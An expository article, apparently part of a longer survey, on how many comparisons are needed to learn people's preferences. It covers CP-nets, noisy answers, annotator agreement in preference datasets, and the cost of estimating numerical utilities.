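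Koriche and Zanuttini show that corrections alone are not enough if they can involve pairs that differ in several attributes, even when each attribute has at most one parent. Suppose 20 attributes form a chain in an unknown order, and each one matters only once the attribute before it has its good value. An unhelpful correction compares an outcome that has ten good values with one that has none. This rules out only the orders in which exactly those ten attributes come first, which is one order in 184,756. If their algorithm can also ask membership queries, it needs at most 21 corrections and 175 queries for this case.

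### Does anyone answer equivalence queries?

Other behaviour besides Susan's changes of outfit can stand in for an answer to an equivalence query. In Koriche and Zanuttini's flight example, the robot lists three flights in an order that fits its current model, and Susan books the second. Her booking shows that she prefers it to the first, which the model did not predict. A program could also go through a file of her past choices until it finds one that contradicts the model. Either way, the number of mistakes never exceeds the worst-case number of equivalence queries.

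Alanazi and colleagues are not convinced, because in the only real applications they know of, a program answers the equivalence queries. In software verification, for example, a checker can test a guess about how a program behaves and return a case where the guess fails. In *Preference Elicitation and Query Learning* (2004), Blum, Jackson and colleagues had already called equivalence queries "quite unnatural" for eliciting preferences. They study auctions in which people bid on bundles of items. The software only has to find the best way to divide the items, which may not require a full model of anyone's preferences.

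Auctions also allow a more natural question that can serve much the same purpose. In a *demand query*, the software names prices and asks the bidder what they would buy. Blum and colleagues mention work by Lahaie and Parkes in which the software can set a price for each whole bundle. It can then price every bundle at what its model predicts the bidder would pay. If the model undervalues some bundle, that bundle is a bargain, and the bidder's choice reveals the mistake. The bidder only has to choose what to buy, though finding the best bargain among many bundles can still be a lot of work.

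### Learning from random comparisons

Some systems cannot choose which comparisons to ask and must learn from whatever choices people happen to make. Michael and Papageorgiou (2013) ran the first experiments with a CP-net learner of this kind in *An Empirical Investigation of Ceteris Paribus Learnability*. They present it as an advantage that the learner is minimally intrusive.

A short calculation shows how many random comparisons are enough. Suppose a model is wrong on more than a fraction ε of comparisons. The chance that it agrees with $m$ random answers is then at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. If there are $M$ models in all, the chance that any model this bad survives is at most $M(1-\varepsilon)^m$. To keep that below δ, it is enough to have

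$$m \geq \frac{\ln M + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

For 20 attributes with at most one parent each, $\ln M$ is about 72. To be 95 percent sure that its error is at most 1 percent, a learner needs at most 7,471 random swaps. For an error of at most 10 percent, it needs at most 748. If the learner chooses the swaps, it needs at most 135 answers to identify the CP-net exactly.

The general rate for approximate learning is $(d + \ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$, up to a constant factor, where the VC dimension $d$ replaces $\ln M$. Alanazi and colleagues rely on this rate when they use the VC dimension to measure how hard CP-nets are to learn. *Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions* (2012) gives the same rate for models that weigh $d$ attributes when the data are spread evenly through a ball. In that setting, a learner that chooses which examples to label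 needs exponentially fewer labels as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

These figures count only answers. The time a computer needs to find a model that fits those answers depends heavily on the kind of pair. Each swap concerns one attribute, so the learner can check each attribute's answers separately against every small group of possible parents. With 20 attributes and at most three parents, there are 1,160 possible groups for each attribute. To avoid cycles, a program can settle the attributes one by one and take parents only from those already settled, which requires little computing time.

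Pairs that differ in two attributes are much harder to learn from. Suppose Susan prefers a black jacket with a white shirt to a white jacket with a red shirt. The reason could be the jacket, the shirt, or a dependency between them, and each explanation restricts how the learner can explain her other answers. Dimopoulos, Michael and Athienitou (2009), in *Ceteris Paribus Preference Elicitation with Predictive Guarantees*, prove that fitting a CP-net to such data is intractable. According to a summary by Alanazi and colleagues, the problem is NP-hard for acyclic CP-nets with a fixed limit of two or more parents per attribute, even if no pair differs in more than two attributes. Under standard assumptions, therefore, no algorithm can learn these CP-nets approximately from arbitrary pairs in polynomial time.

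The same number of answers is enough even when the pairs aren't restricted to swaps, because the calculation above doesn't depend on that restriction. But without it, finding a model that fits the answers becomes impractical. Dimopoulos and colleagues also give an algorithm that is efficient when the pairs meet certain conditions. Swaps always meet them if the tables are complete. For a fixed limit of $k$ parents, the algorithm's running time grows roughly as $n^k$.

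### Simulated people and arbitrary pairs

Worst-case guarantees don't show how well a simple method does on typical CP-nets. In *Learning CP-net Preferences Online from User Queries*, Guerin, Allen and Goldsmith tested this with simulated people, each a randomly generated CP-net with at most five parents per attribute.

Guerin and colleagues' learner first asks which value of each attribute the person generally prefers. Then, for each attribute in turn, it asks about random pairs that differ in that attribute and possibly in others. It looks for a small set of parents that explains all the answers so far, and settles on one once it has a fixed number of relevant comparisons. If it finds none, it keeps the general preference. The researchers tested the learned model on pairs where the simulated person had a preference, checking whether the model agreed, disagreed or left the pair unranked.

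The table gives the share of pairs on which the two agreed, averaged over 30 random CP-nets with as many arrows as attributes.

| Attributes | 5 comparisons per attribute | 10 per attribute | 20 per attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 79% | 94% | 98% |
| 8 | 69% | 77% | 75% |
| 10 | 65% | 65% | 53% |
| 12 | 57% | 65% | 42% |

The learned models rarely contradicted the person's preferences. With ten or more comparisons per attribute, they did so on at most 4 percent of pairs, and nearly all the other failures were pairs they left unranked. They left pairs unranked more often when there were more attributes, partly because the researchers used a quick test that leaves some pairs unranked even when the CP-net orders them.

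More comparisons did not always help. With 12 attributes, going from 10 to 20 comparisons per attribute cut the model's agreement with the person from 65 to 42 percent of pairs, which Guerin and colleagues attributed to overfitting. The best number was usually between 8 and 14 per attribute. With ten attributes it was nine, or about 90 comparisons in all, and the model then agreed with the person on 72 percent of pairs. That is a useful result from so few of the 523,776 possible pairs, but it falls well short of identifying the CP-net.

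The learner also did worse when it allowed too few parents per attribute. With seven attributes and simulated people who had up to five parents per attribute, agreement was 90 percent when the learner allowed five parents, 70 percent when it allowed four, and 25 percent when it allowed one. Disagreement stayed between 2 and 4 percent, so in these tests setting the limit too low mostly left pairs unranked.

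The questions in these experiments were mostly random. The main results come from a version that keeps settled attributes fixed, so that each pair differs only in attributes still in doubt. Agreement was slightly lower without this restriction. No real people took part, and Guerin and colleagues say it is still an open question whether CP-nets can capture human preferences.

### Ranking items with known positions

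*Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) analyses a setting in which choosing the pairs makes a far larger difference. Each item is a point in $d$-dimensional space, and the learner knows where the points are. The person has an ideal point somewhere in the same space and always prefers the item closer to it. The learner has to work out the person's full ranking of the items.

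If any order is possible, ranking 100 songs takes at least 525 comparisons in the worst case. Placing the songs on a two-dimensional map leaves about 12 million possible rankings, which lowers the bound to 24 comparisons. In general, $n$ items in $d$ dimensions allow on the order of $n^{2d}$ rankings, and a learner needs about $2d\log_2 n$ answers to tell them apart.

Each answer shows which side of the line halfway between the two songs the ideal point lies on. Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm adds the songs one at a time in random order and asks about a pair only if the earlier answers don't already determine the result. The region that can contain the ideal point soon becomes so small that most new lines miss it, and the algorithm can infer those results without asking. On average over all possible rankings, the number of questions is proportional to $d \log n$.

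Choosing pairs at random works very badly for this task. The region for the true ranking is bordered by at least $d$ lines, and the ranking remains uncertain until the learner has asked about every one of them. For the 100 songs, a random selection must include at least 4,825 of the 4,950 pairs to have a 95 percent chance of settling the ranking.

Many of those comparisons are needed only because the ranking must be perfect. If the learner may get 5 percent of pairs wrong, 387 random comparisons are enough according to the formula, again with 95 percent confidence. That is less than a tenth of 4,825, though still far above the minimum of 24 for a perfect ranking.

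The logarithmic result depends on knowing the positions and on the person answering every question correctly. It is also an average. Jamieson and Nowak show that for some arrangements of the items in two or more dimensions, any learner may need at least $n-1$ questions, which would be 99 for the songs.

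## What happens when people answer wrongly or inconsistently?

The search for Susan's price limit took only seven answers, and the search for the parents of 20 attributes took at most 135, because each answer permanently ruled out some possibilities. A wrong answer can rule out the correct one. If Susan errs on 1 percent of questions, she has about a one-in-four chance of answering all 135 correctly.

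How the robot can handle a wrong answer depends on whether Susan would repeat it if asked again. She may make a *fresh error*, such as pressing the wrong button or wavering between two shirts she likes about equally, and then she may give the right answer the next time the robot asks. But if she has misunderstood what the robot means by a trench coat, she will give the same wrong answer every time. Repeating the question does not correct this *persistent error*.

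### The cost of a majority vote

Suppose all of Susan's errors are fresh and she errs 30 percent of the time. The robot can ask each question $R$ times and go with the majority. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, limits the chance that the majority is wrong. For an error rate $p$ below one half, it is at most

$$e^{-2R(1/2-p)^2},$$

which for $p = 0.3$ is $e^{-0.08R}$. The robot has 135 chances to go wrong, so to keep the overall risk of failure to 5 percent it needs

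$$135\,e^{-0.08R} \leq 0.05.$$

The smallest $R$ that satisfies this is 99. That makes 13,365 answers, or more than 18 hours at five seconds each.

Hoeffding's inequality overestimates the number of repeats needed. An exact calculation with the binomial distribution gives 65 repeats, or 8,775 answers in total. The robot needs even fewer answers if, instead of fixing the number of repeats in advance, it repeats each question until one answer is ten ahead of the other. This keeps the chance of error within the same 5 percent. The right answer's lead grows by an average of 0.4 per reply, so reaching a lead of ten takes about 25 replies.

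No method can avoid the cost of noise altogether. *Noisy Search with Comparative Feedback* (2012) gives a lower bound for a binary search among $n$ items of about

$$\frac{\log_2 n}{1 - H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The denominator is the most information, in bits, that an answer can carry when it is wrong with probability $p$. At 30 percent it is 0.119 bits, so a learner needs about 8.4 answers for each bit. Singling out one CP-net over 20 attributes with at most one parent each takes 103.5 bits, or about 870 answers. (A learner that may fail 5 percent of the time could manage with slightly fewer.)

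| Error rate | Fixed number of repeats (Hoeffding) | Repeats until one answer leads, on average | Information limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3,375 | 675 | 195 |
| 20% | 5,940 | 1,350 | 370 |
| 30% | 13,365 | 3,375 | 870 |
| 40% | 53,460 | 13,500 | 3,560 |

The number of comparisons needed rises steeply as the error rate approaches 50 percent, where answers carry no information. Halving the distance to 50 percent, for example by going from 30 to 40 percent, roughly quadruples every figure in the table.

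### Binary search with wrong answers

A majority vote treats every question as if the robot could never return to it, even though later answers in a binary search can reveal an earlier mistake. Suppose Susan would pay up to $600 extra for a direct flight but wrongly says no to $500. The robot then searches below $500, and she keeps saying she would pay more. After several such answers, the robot should lower its confidence in the first one.

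Feige, Raghavan and Upfal turned this idea into an algorithm in 1994. Before each new question, the robot asks again about the two ends of its current range. If Susan's answers put her limit outside the range, the robot goes back to the wider range it had before. A wrong answer then adds a few extra questions. If 30 percent of answers are wrong, the robot has to repeat each check a few times to make a step more likely to go the right way than the wrong way, but the number of repeats doesn't grow with the length of the search. *Compressed Communication Complexity of Longest Common Prefixes* (2018) states that the search among $n$ positions takes on the order of $\log(n/Q)$ answers, where $Q$ is the allowed chance of failure.

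Another method never discards a possibility. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (Nowak, 2009) credits it to Burnashev and Zigangirov and, independently, to Karp and Kleinberg. The robot gives every price the same weight at the start and asks about $500, which has half the weight on either side. If Susan says she would still fly direct, the robot multiplies the weights above $500 by 0.7 and those below by 0.3, then rescales them. The upper half now has 70 percent of the weight, so the robot next asks about $643, which has equal weight on both sides. A binary search that assumes error-free answers would ask about $750 instead. If Susan says no to $643, the robot next asks about $541, and if she says yes, about $745.

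Nowak extends this method beyond thresholds and compares it with repetition. If the search takes $n_0$ questions without errors, his bound for repeating each question is on the order of $n_0\log(n_0/\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure. Using weights instead removes the extra logarithmic factor. His proof requires the robot to use an error rate slightly above the true one, so that no single answer changes the weights too much.

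His guarantee also requires the robot to be able to move from any question to any other in small steps, each of which changes the answer under only one of the possible models. Questions about prices meet this condition, but swaps don't, because changing the jacket in a question about shirts can change the answer under every CP-net in which the jacket is a parent of the shirt. The robot can still use noisy binary search for each of its 19 searches for a parent. But a question about shirts gives no information about hats, so the robot has to become nearly certain about each attribute separately. Learning a CP-net therefore still takes some of the extra answers that repetition requires, so the robot needs more than the information limit of 870.

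Another weakness of searching for a threshold is that it leads the robot towards prices at which Susan hardly cares either way, and people err most on such questions. Under the logistic choice model, an error rate of 30 percent corresponds to a difference in utility of 0.85. At a difference of 0.1, the error rate is 47.5 percent, and the robot needs about 555 answers to learn a single bit. But a mistake about two options that are almost equally good does Susan very little harm.

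Her answers may also fit none of the models the robot considers. As a safeguard, Nowak suggests that the robot spend a third of its questions on the weighted search and a third on random questions, and pick the best model from each. It then spends the last third on questions where the two models disagree, and keeps the model that makes fewer mistakes there. With 3,000 questions, the expected error rate of the model it keeps is at most 3.2 percentage points above that of the better of the two.

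### When asking again doesn't help

Alanazi and colleagues study persistent errors in learning CP-nets. They assume an adversary picks a set of swaps in advance, and Susan gives the same wrong answer whenever the robot asks about one of them. In a milder version, she says she doesn't know. They admit that such persistence may seem unrealistic, but point out that it amounts to never asking the same question twice, and software often doesn't repeat questions anyway, to avoid annoying people.

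Whether the robot can still succeed depends on how many swaps each row of a table covers. If an attribute has $k$ parents, each row of its table covers $2^{n-1-k}$ swaps, one for every setting of the remaining attributes. In Susan's wardrobe, the row for a black jacket and white trousers covers eight swaps, which differ only in coat, hat and shoes. If she answers all eight wrongly, the robot learns the opposite of her preference, and none of her answers about the other 184 swaps contradicts it. Alanazi and colleagues therefore prove that no learner is guaranteed to identify the CP-net if the adversary can corrupt $2^{n-1-k}$ swaps.

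With 20 binary attributes and one parent each, a row of a preference table covers 262,144 swaps, or 2.5 percent of the total. With three parents each, a row covers 65,536. If the number of parents is unlimited, a row may cover just one swap, so a single wrong answer is enough to prevent the learner from recovering the correct preferences.

Errors are easier to correct if they are spread out. For each question in Alanazi and colleagues' algorithm, the robot asks $n-1$ variants, each with one of the other attributes changed, and takes the majority answer. To check Susan's choice of shirt, it would ask about the same outfit with a different coat, then a different hat, and so on. Only a change to a parent can alter the right answer, so with 20 attributes and one parent each, at least 18 of the 19 variants have the same right answer as the original question.

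The robot then provably identifies the CP-net as long as Susan is wrong on at most seven of the 19 variants of any question. Asking every variant raises the number of questions from 135 to 2,565. If she says "I don't know" whenever she would otherwise answer wrongly, the robot needs the variants only for the questions she can't answer, and up to 16 of the 19 may go unanswered. With three parents per attribute, the robot can tolerate five wrong answers out of 19, and the total rises to 30,970 questions. The guarantee holds only with more than $2k+2$ attributes, so it doesn't cover Susan's wardrobe, which has six attributes and up to two parents per attribute ($k=2$).

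The limit of seven is fairly strict. If Susan's persistent errors fell at random on 30 percent of swaps, she would exceed it on about 18 percent of questions. At 10 percent, she would exceed it on about three questions in 10,000.

A bigger problem is that persistent errors may not be spread out at all. Someone who has misunderstood "trench coat" will be wrong about many similar outfits, and the robot uses those same outfits to check her answers. Research on text labelling also suggests that mistakes and disagreements cluster. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models disagreed with human labellers mostly on texts that the humans also disagreed about, and attributed much of this to ambiguity in the texts or the instructions.

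### Learning an approximate CP-net from noisy choices

If the robot doesn't need the exact CP-net, it can let the errors average out. *Online learning of acyclic conditional preference networks from noisy data* (Labernia, Zanuttini and colleagues, 2017) presents an algorithm that updates its CP-net as choices arrive. The algorithm measures how well a possible parent explains the choices, using information theory, and uses Hoeffding's bound to determine when the evidence is strong enough to add one.

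The simplified example in which Susan's choice of shirt depends only on her jacket shows how such measures work. With 30 percent errors, she picks the red shirt 70 percent of the time with a black jacket and 30 percent of the time with a white one. If both jackets are equally common, she is equally likely to pick either shirt when the jacket is unknown, which is one bit of uncertainty. Knowing the jacket lowers this to 0.88 bits, while knowing the hat leaves it at one. Over enough choices, the jacket's effect becomes clear, even though many of the choices contradict the rule. However, looking at one possible parent at a time can miss a dependence. In the full example, where Susan wants a red shirt if her jacket and trousers match, the robot learns nothing about her choice from either garment alone.

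According to Alanazi and colleagues, the noise in this work represents differences between the members of a group, and the learner's target is a CP-net of the group's overall preference. Labernia and colleagues prove that their algorithm comes close to this CP-net, and report that it was effective in tests on synthetic and real data. In a related article, *Query-based learning of acyclic conditional preference networks from contradictory preferences* (Labernia, Yger and colleagues, 2018), the learner asks questions and handles contradictions between several users.

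### How often people repeat their answers

The simplest way to measure fresh error is to ask people the same question twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of chatbot responses to their own past queries. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 cases, or 68 percent. If each answer had the same independent chance of error, that chance would be 20 percent.

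People who had called one response much better chose it again 74 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for those who had called it slightly better. The logistic choice model predicts a difference in this direction, but with so few people and pairs, it could be due to chance. Participants could also call two responses about the same, so some of those who changed their answer may have switched to a tie.

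Consistency varies across other tasks. In *Understanding depression treatment and perinatal service preferences of Kenyan pregnant adolescents*, survey respondents could choose one of two service packages or decline both, and they gave the same answer to a repeated question 57.9 percent of the time. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they saw the same responses again in reverse order, they gave the same rating in 16 to 19 of 24 cases, depending on the kind of similarity, and were never more than one point off. Similarity judgments may be more stable than preferences.

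Repeat tests cannot detect errors that are made the same way each time. *From Citations to Contributions* (2026) found that a language model repeated its own judgments about research papers more reliably than human annotators did, but warns that the model may be repeating the same bias. A person who always picks the longer response without reading it would also look consistent on a repeat test.

### How often labellers agree

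Developers of language models more often compare the answers of different people. Agreement varies widely with the task. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two people agreed on which of two arguments was more persuasive only 56 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Under the logistic choice model, agreement should rise steadily with the gap in quality between the arguments. It did not, but a language model judged the quality, and its judgments may not match what people find persuasive.

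Many researchers report agreement as a kappa statistic, which is 0 when people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three people compared each of 400 pairs of responses in conversations about dementia care and reached a kappa of 0.52. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.89 for more than 40,000 comparisons of language-model responses, using a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

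That last figure describes the data after filtering. Three to five people judged each pair, and Wang and colleagues kept the three judgments that agreed most, then dropped pairs on which even those three differed widely. This kind of filter can produce agreement even from random answers. If five people each chose between two responses by tossing a coin, at least three would always agree. Wang and colleagues attribute the high figure partly to this filtering, along with strict recruitment and quality control.

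In an earlier dataset from the same series, measured agreement between annotators depended heavily on how the data were processed. According to *HelpSteer2* (2024), kappa for helpfulness ratings rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after quality checks, which included removing annotators who often disagreed with others. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) restored the pairs that the developers had excluded because of disagreement, derived preferences from the ratings, and found a kappa of 0.389. In MultiPref, a different dataset with four annotators per pair, kappa was 0.268.

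### From agreement to error rates

Suppose two labellers agree on 73 percent of pairs. If every pair has a right answer and each labeller independently errs with probability $p$, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$(1-p)^2 + p^2 = 0.73,$$

which gives $p \approx 0.16$. At this rate, a majority of three labellers would be wrong about 7 percent of the time, and more labellers would reduce the error further.

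The same 73 percent could arise without any errors if everyone had the same preference on 46 percent of pairs and people were evenly divided on the other 54 percent. Two labellers would then agree on all of the first group and half of the second. On the divided pairs, collecting more labels would give a better estimate of how many people are on each side, but it would never identify a single right answer.

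A third labeller does not help to tell independent errors from divided tastes, because all three would agree on 59.5 percent of pairs in either case. Four labellers would split two against two on 11 percent of pairs if their errors were independent, and on 20 percent if their tastes were divided. Asking the same people again is more informative, because people who disagreed over taste would repeat their answers, while people who made fresh errors each time would agree with themselves no more often than with each other.

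Zhang and colleagues found that, leaving aside pairs with only ties or slight preferences, annotators disagreed about which response was better on 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2. They read samples of these pairs and sorted them by cause, allowing several causes per pair. The most common cause was the length of the responses, which played a part in 38 percent of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 44 percent in HelpSteer2. For example, one user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and got one answer of 356 words and another of 53. In about a fifth of cases, the request was unclear and each response interpreted it in a different but reasonable way. Mistakes in a response, which some annotators may have missed or minded less, played a part in 14 and 24 percent, respectively.

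Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than annotators' errors. Categorizing the disagreements also required judgment, and when three of the researchers sorted the same 100 pairs, their agreement (kappa) was just under 0.6. Still, the examples make it hard to believe that all disagreement is independent error around one right answer.

### Which questions are easier to answer?

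The algorithms for CP-nets ask about swaps, and research on choice surveys suggests that people find such questions easier. *Attribute level overlap (and color coding) can reduce task complexity* (Jonker, Donkers and colleagues, 2018) tested questions in which the two options had the same value for some of their attributes. This overlap made people's choices 30 percent more consistent and cut the dropout rate by 30 percent. When colours also highlighted the differences, consistency rose by more than 60 percent.

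One reason may be that people don't take in everything they see. In *Effect of Level Overlap and Color Coding on Attribute Non-Attendance*, respondents paid attention to two of five attributes on average when the options shared no values, three when they shared some, and four when colours were added as well. Dropout across these three designs fell from 14 to 10 to 8 percent. Dropout is only a rough sign of fatigue, since it doesn't count people who keep answering but stop paying attention. Even so, a survey that loses one respondent in ten is a poor model for one that asks thousands of questions.

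These results don't mean that people find it easy to choose between any two similar options. A swap may involve a single attribute that Susan cares a lot about. But two good responses from a language model may differ in every sentence and still be almost equally useful, in which case her choice is likely to be unstable.

Algorithms that invent their own questions may also describe options that nobody would meet in real life. This was less of a problem than expected in an experiment by Vetschera, Weitzl and Wolfsteiner (2014), *Implausible alternatives in eliciting multi-attribute value functions*. Participants compared shops that differed in distance, price, quality and size. A basic rule is that a shop that is better in some respects and worse in none should be preferred. Participants who saw only plausible shops broke this rule in 17.9 percent of cases, compared with 9.0 percent for those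 who also saw implausible ones. Seeing implausible shops did not make people more consistent about how much one attribute matters relative to another, which a numerical utility has to capture.

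## How many comparisons does a numerical utility need, and how few suffice for a good decision?

Suppose Susan's black jacket and black trousers turn out to be different shades, so she can't wear them together. Her robot has all six rows of her CP-net but can't determine from them which of the two she would rather give up.

One more comparison is sometimes enough to complete Susan's ranking of the eight outfits. The robot can ask whether she prefers a black jacket, white trousers and a red shirt to a white jacket, black trousers and a white shirt. The first outfit has the shirt she likes less with that jacket and trousers, and the second has the shirt she likes more. If she still picks the first, she prefers the outfit with the black jacket in all four pairs that her CP-net left unranked. With 20 attributes, there are far too many such trade-offs to ask about one by one. A numerical utility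 would settle them all, but the robot would have to learn its numbers.

### How many numbers a utility has

The simplest kind is an *additive* utility, in which each attribute contributes a fixed amount:

$$u(x) = u_1(x_1) + u_2(x_2) + \dots + u_n(x_n).$$

An additive utility over 20 two-valued attributes takes 20 numbers, one for the worth of each attribute's better value. But it cannot express a conditional preference, because a red shirt would be worth the same with every suit.

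A *generalised additive independence* (GAI) utility adds up contributions from groups of attributes, which may overlap. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012) credits the idea to Peter Fishburn. He also showed that a person has such a utility if and only if they are indifferent between any two gambles that give the same odds to every combination of values within each group.

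Suppose Susan's preferences for shirts and for shoes each depend only on her jacket. Her utility for an outfit is then the sum of one entry from a jacket-and-shirt table and one from a jacket-and-shoes table. These entries are partly arbitrary, because adding 10 to both black-jacket entries in the first table and subtracting 10 from both in the second changes no outfit's total. For 20 two-valued attributes, the table below therefore gives both the total number of entries and the number left after removing this redundancy and a constant that shifts every outcome equally.

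| Groups of attributes | Table entries | Independent numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Single attributes (additive) | 40 | 20 |
| Neighbouring pairs (1–2, 2–3, and so on) | 76 | 39 |
| Four neighbours (1–4, 2–5, and so on) | 272 | 143 |
| All 20 in one group | 1,048,576 | 1,048,575 |

The last three totals equal the maximum number of rows in a CP-net over 20 attributes when each attribute can have up to one parent, up to three, or any number. They match because, in both models, an attribute needs one entry for each setting of the earlier attributes it interacts with. But each entry in a CP-net is a single yes or no, while each entry in a utility is a number. If Susan answers correctly, seven answers can narrow a number to less than 1 percent of its original range, as they did for her price limit. At that precision, the utility with groups of four takes about 1,000 answers and the additive one about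 140.

### Asking about a few attributes at a time

Decision analysts commonly measure how strongly someone prefers one outcome to another with a *standard gamble*. They assign the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. The person then chooses between getting some other outcome for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability $p$ and the worst otherwise. If the person prefers the certain outcome, its utility is above $p$, and if they prefer the gamble, it is below $p$. Each comparison therefore puts a numerical bound on the outcome's utility.

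Gambles over complete outcomes soon become unmanageable. People can meaningfully compare options with no more than five or six attributes, according to a review that Braziunas and Boutilier cite in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012). They therefore ask about one group of attributes at a time. To learn the table for jacket and shirt, the robot first fixes the shoes, because shoes share a group with the jacket. It can then ask Susan whether she would prefer the black jacket with the white shirt for certain, or a gamble that gives her the black jacket with the red shirt 60 percent of the time and the white jacket with the red shirt otherwise. The robot doesn't need to mention the coat, hat or trousers, because Braziunas and Boutilier prove that her answer cannot depend on them if her utility has the assumed groups.

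These local answers place each entry on a scale from the worst to the best combination in its own group. The robot must still ask about complete outfits to learn how much each group matters compared with the others. The utilities of two complete outfits per group are enough, and a car-rental problem with 13 groups would similarly take 26 utilities of complete options. Local questions don't help with an additive utility over two-valued attributes, because each attribute has only a best and a worst value. The robot only has to learn how much each attribute matters.

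None of these methods learns the groups, so the robot needs to know them in advance. People also struggle with questions about gambles. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, report that people need training to answer them and that a significant share still give inconsistent answers, especially near the point of indifference.

### Why a ranking doesn't reveal strength

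Suppose a black jacket is worth 3 to Susan, black trousers 1.5, and a shirt that suits the rest of the outfit 1. Her eight outfits have utilities from 0 to 5.5. If the black jacket were worth 30 instead, the outfits would be in the same order. So no comparison between two outfits, answered without error, could show whether Susan mildly dislikes the white jacket or can't bear it.

A gamble could show whether her preferred jacket is worth 3 or 30. The robot offers her a choice between the white jacket with black trousers and a white shirt for certain, and a gamble with a 20 percent chance of her favourite outfit and an 80 percent chance of her least favourite. The certain outfit has a utility of 2.5. If her preferred jacket is worth 3, the gamble is worth 1.1 on average and she declines it. If the jacket is worth 30, the gamble is worth 6.5 and she accepts.

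Inconsistent answers can also reveal how strong a preference is. Under the logistic choice model, if the jacket is worth 3 to Susan, she picks the black jacket with white trousers and a red shirt over the white jacket with black trousers and a white shirt only 62 percent of the time. If the jacket is worth 30, she picks the first outfit almost every time. In this model, plain comparisons reveal the size of a difference only through such errors, the same errors that made CP-nets take more comparisons to learn.

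A ranking is enough for choosing between outcomes that are certain. *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) gives a reason to want numbers even then. A learner that knows only part of someone's preferences may pick an option that isn't the best, and without numbers it can't tell how much worse that option might be or whether another question is worthwhile.

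### How the error shrinks with noisy answers

Suppose the robot asks about the same two outfits $m$ times, and Susan chooses the first with probability $p$. According to the logistic formula, the difference in utility is $\ln(p/(1-p))$, so the robot can estimate it from the share of times she chose the first. By chance, that share is typically off by $\sqrt{p(1-p)/m}$. An error in the share changes the estimated difference by $1/(p(1-p))$ times as much, so the estimate has a standard error of about

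$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{m\,p(1-p)}}.$$

| True difference in utility | Better option chosen | Answers for a standard error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 16 |
| 1 | 73% | 21 |
| 3 | 95% | 89 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 602 |

Near-certain answers show which option is better but give little information about how much better. If the utilities differ by 5, Susan has a 51 percent chance of giving the same answer 100 times in a row. If they differ by 10, the chance is over 99 percent. After 100 identical answers, the robot can infer that the difference is probably at least about 3, but it can't rule out 5, 10 or 1,000.

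A utility with many numbers works the same way. Suppose it is linear in $d$ features, $u(x) = w_1f_1(x) + \dots + w_df_d(x)$. All the utilities above have this form, with one feature for each independent number. For the $i$-th comparison, let $z_i$ be the list of differences between the two options' features. The difference in utility is then $w \cdot z_i$, and $p_i$ is the probability that it produces. Each answer gives information about the weights only in the direction of $z_i$, and the amount is proportional to $p_i(1-p_i)$. The total after $m$ answers is the matrix

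$$I = \sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i(1-p_i)\, z_i z_i^\top.$$

Statisticians call this the Fisher information. When $m$ is large, the errors in the most likely weights have a covariance matrix of about $I^{-1}$. If the feature differences are uncorrelated and each has variance $s^2$, and $p_i(1-p_i)$ is about $\kappa$ throughout, then $I$ is roughly $m\kappa s^2$ times the identity matrix. Each weight then has a squared error of $1/(m\kappa s^2)$. For a new pair drawn in the same way, the errors of the $d$ weights add up to a typical error in the predicted difference of

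$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{\kappa m}}.$$

So the error falls as $\sqrt{d/m}$. Doubling the number of features doubles the comparisons needed for the same error, and halving the error quadruples them. Since $\kappa$ is at most 1/4, a typical error of 0.5 requires at least $16d$ comparisons, which is 320 for the additive utility over 20 attributes and 2,288 for the utility with groups of four.

The constant depends on which pairs are compared as well as on $\kappa$. If the cheaper flight in every pair is also slower by a fixed number of minutes per dollar saved, the matrix $I$ has no inverse, and no amount of data will separate the weight on price from the weight on time. The features therefore have to vary independently across the comparisons, which also matters for reward models.

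### Which noisy comparisons are most informative?

The matrix shows that a good question compares options that differ in many features, so that $z_i$ is large, but are close in utility, so that $p_i(1-p_i)$ is near 1/4. A swap changes only one attribute, so the robot learns about only one weight from it.

Suppose a robot is learning an additive utility over 20 attributes, where every better value is worth 1, and wants a standard error of 0.25 on each weight. It needs about 1,630 answers if it asks about swaps, but only about 250 if every pair differs in all 20 attributes and the better values are split between the two options at random. Many of these pairs strongly favor one option, and better questions would reduce the number further, but the robot needs at least 64 answers even if each one is as informative as possible.

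People may not answer such questions equally well. Jonker and colleagues found in survey experiments that choices became more consistent when the two options shared some of their values, so a real Susan would probably answer more erratically, which would reduce the sixfold saving.

Asking only about exact ties would also fail, because she picks each of two equally good options half the time and would still do so if all her weights were ten times larger. To learn how strong her preferences are overall, the robot needs some lopsided questions. Hauser and Toubia (2005), in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, studied marketing surveys that adapt to earlier answers and use numerical responses. They found that looking for balanced questions, where the options are nearly tied, biased the estimates by making small weights too large relative to big ones. Such questions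 were also more likely to be inefficient.

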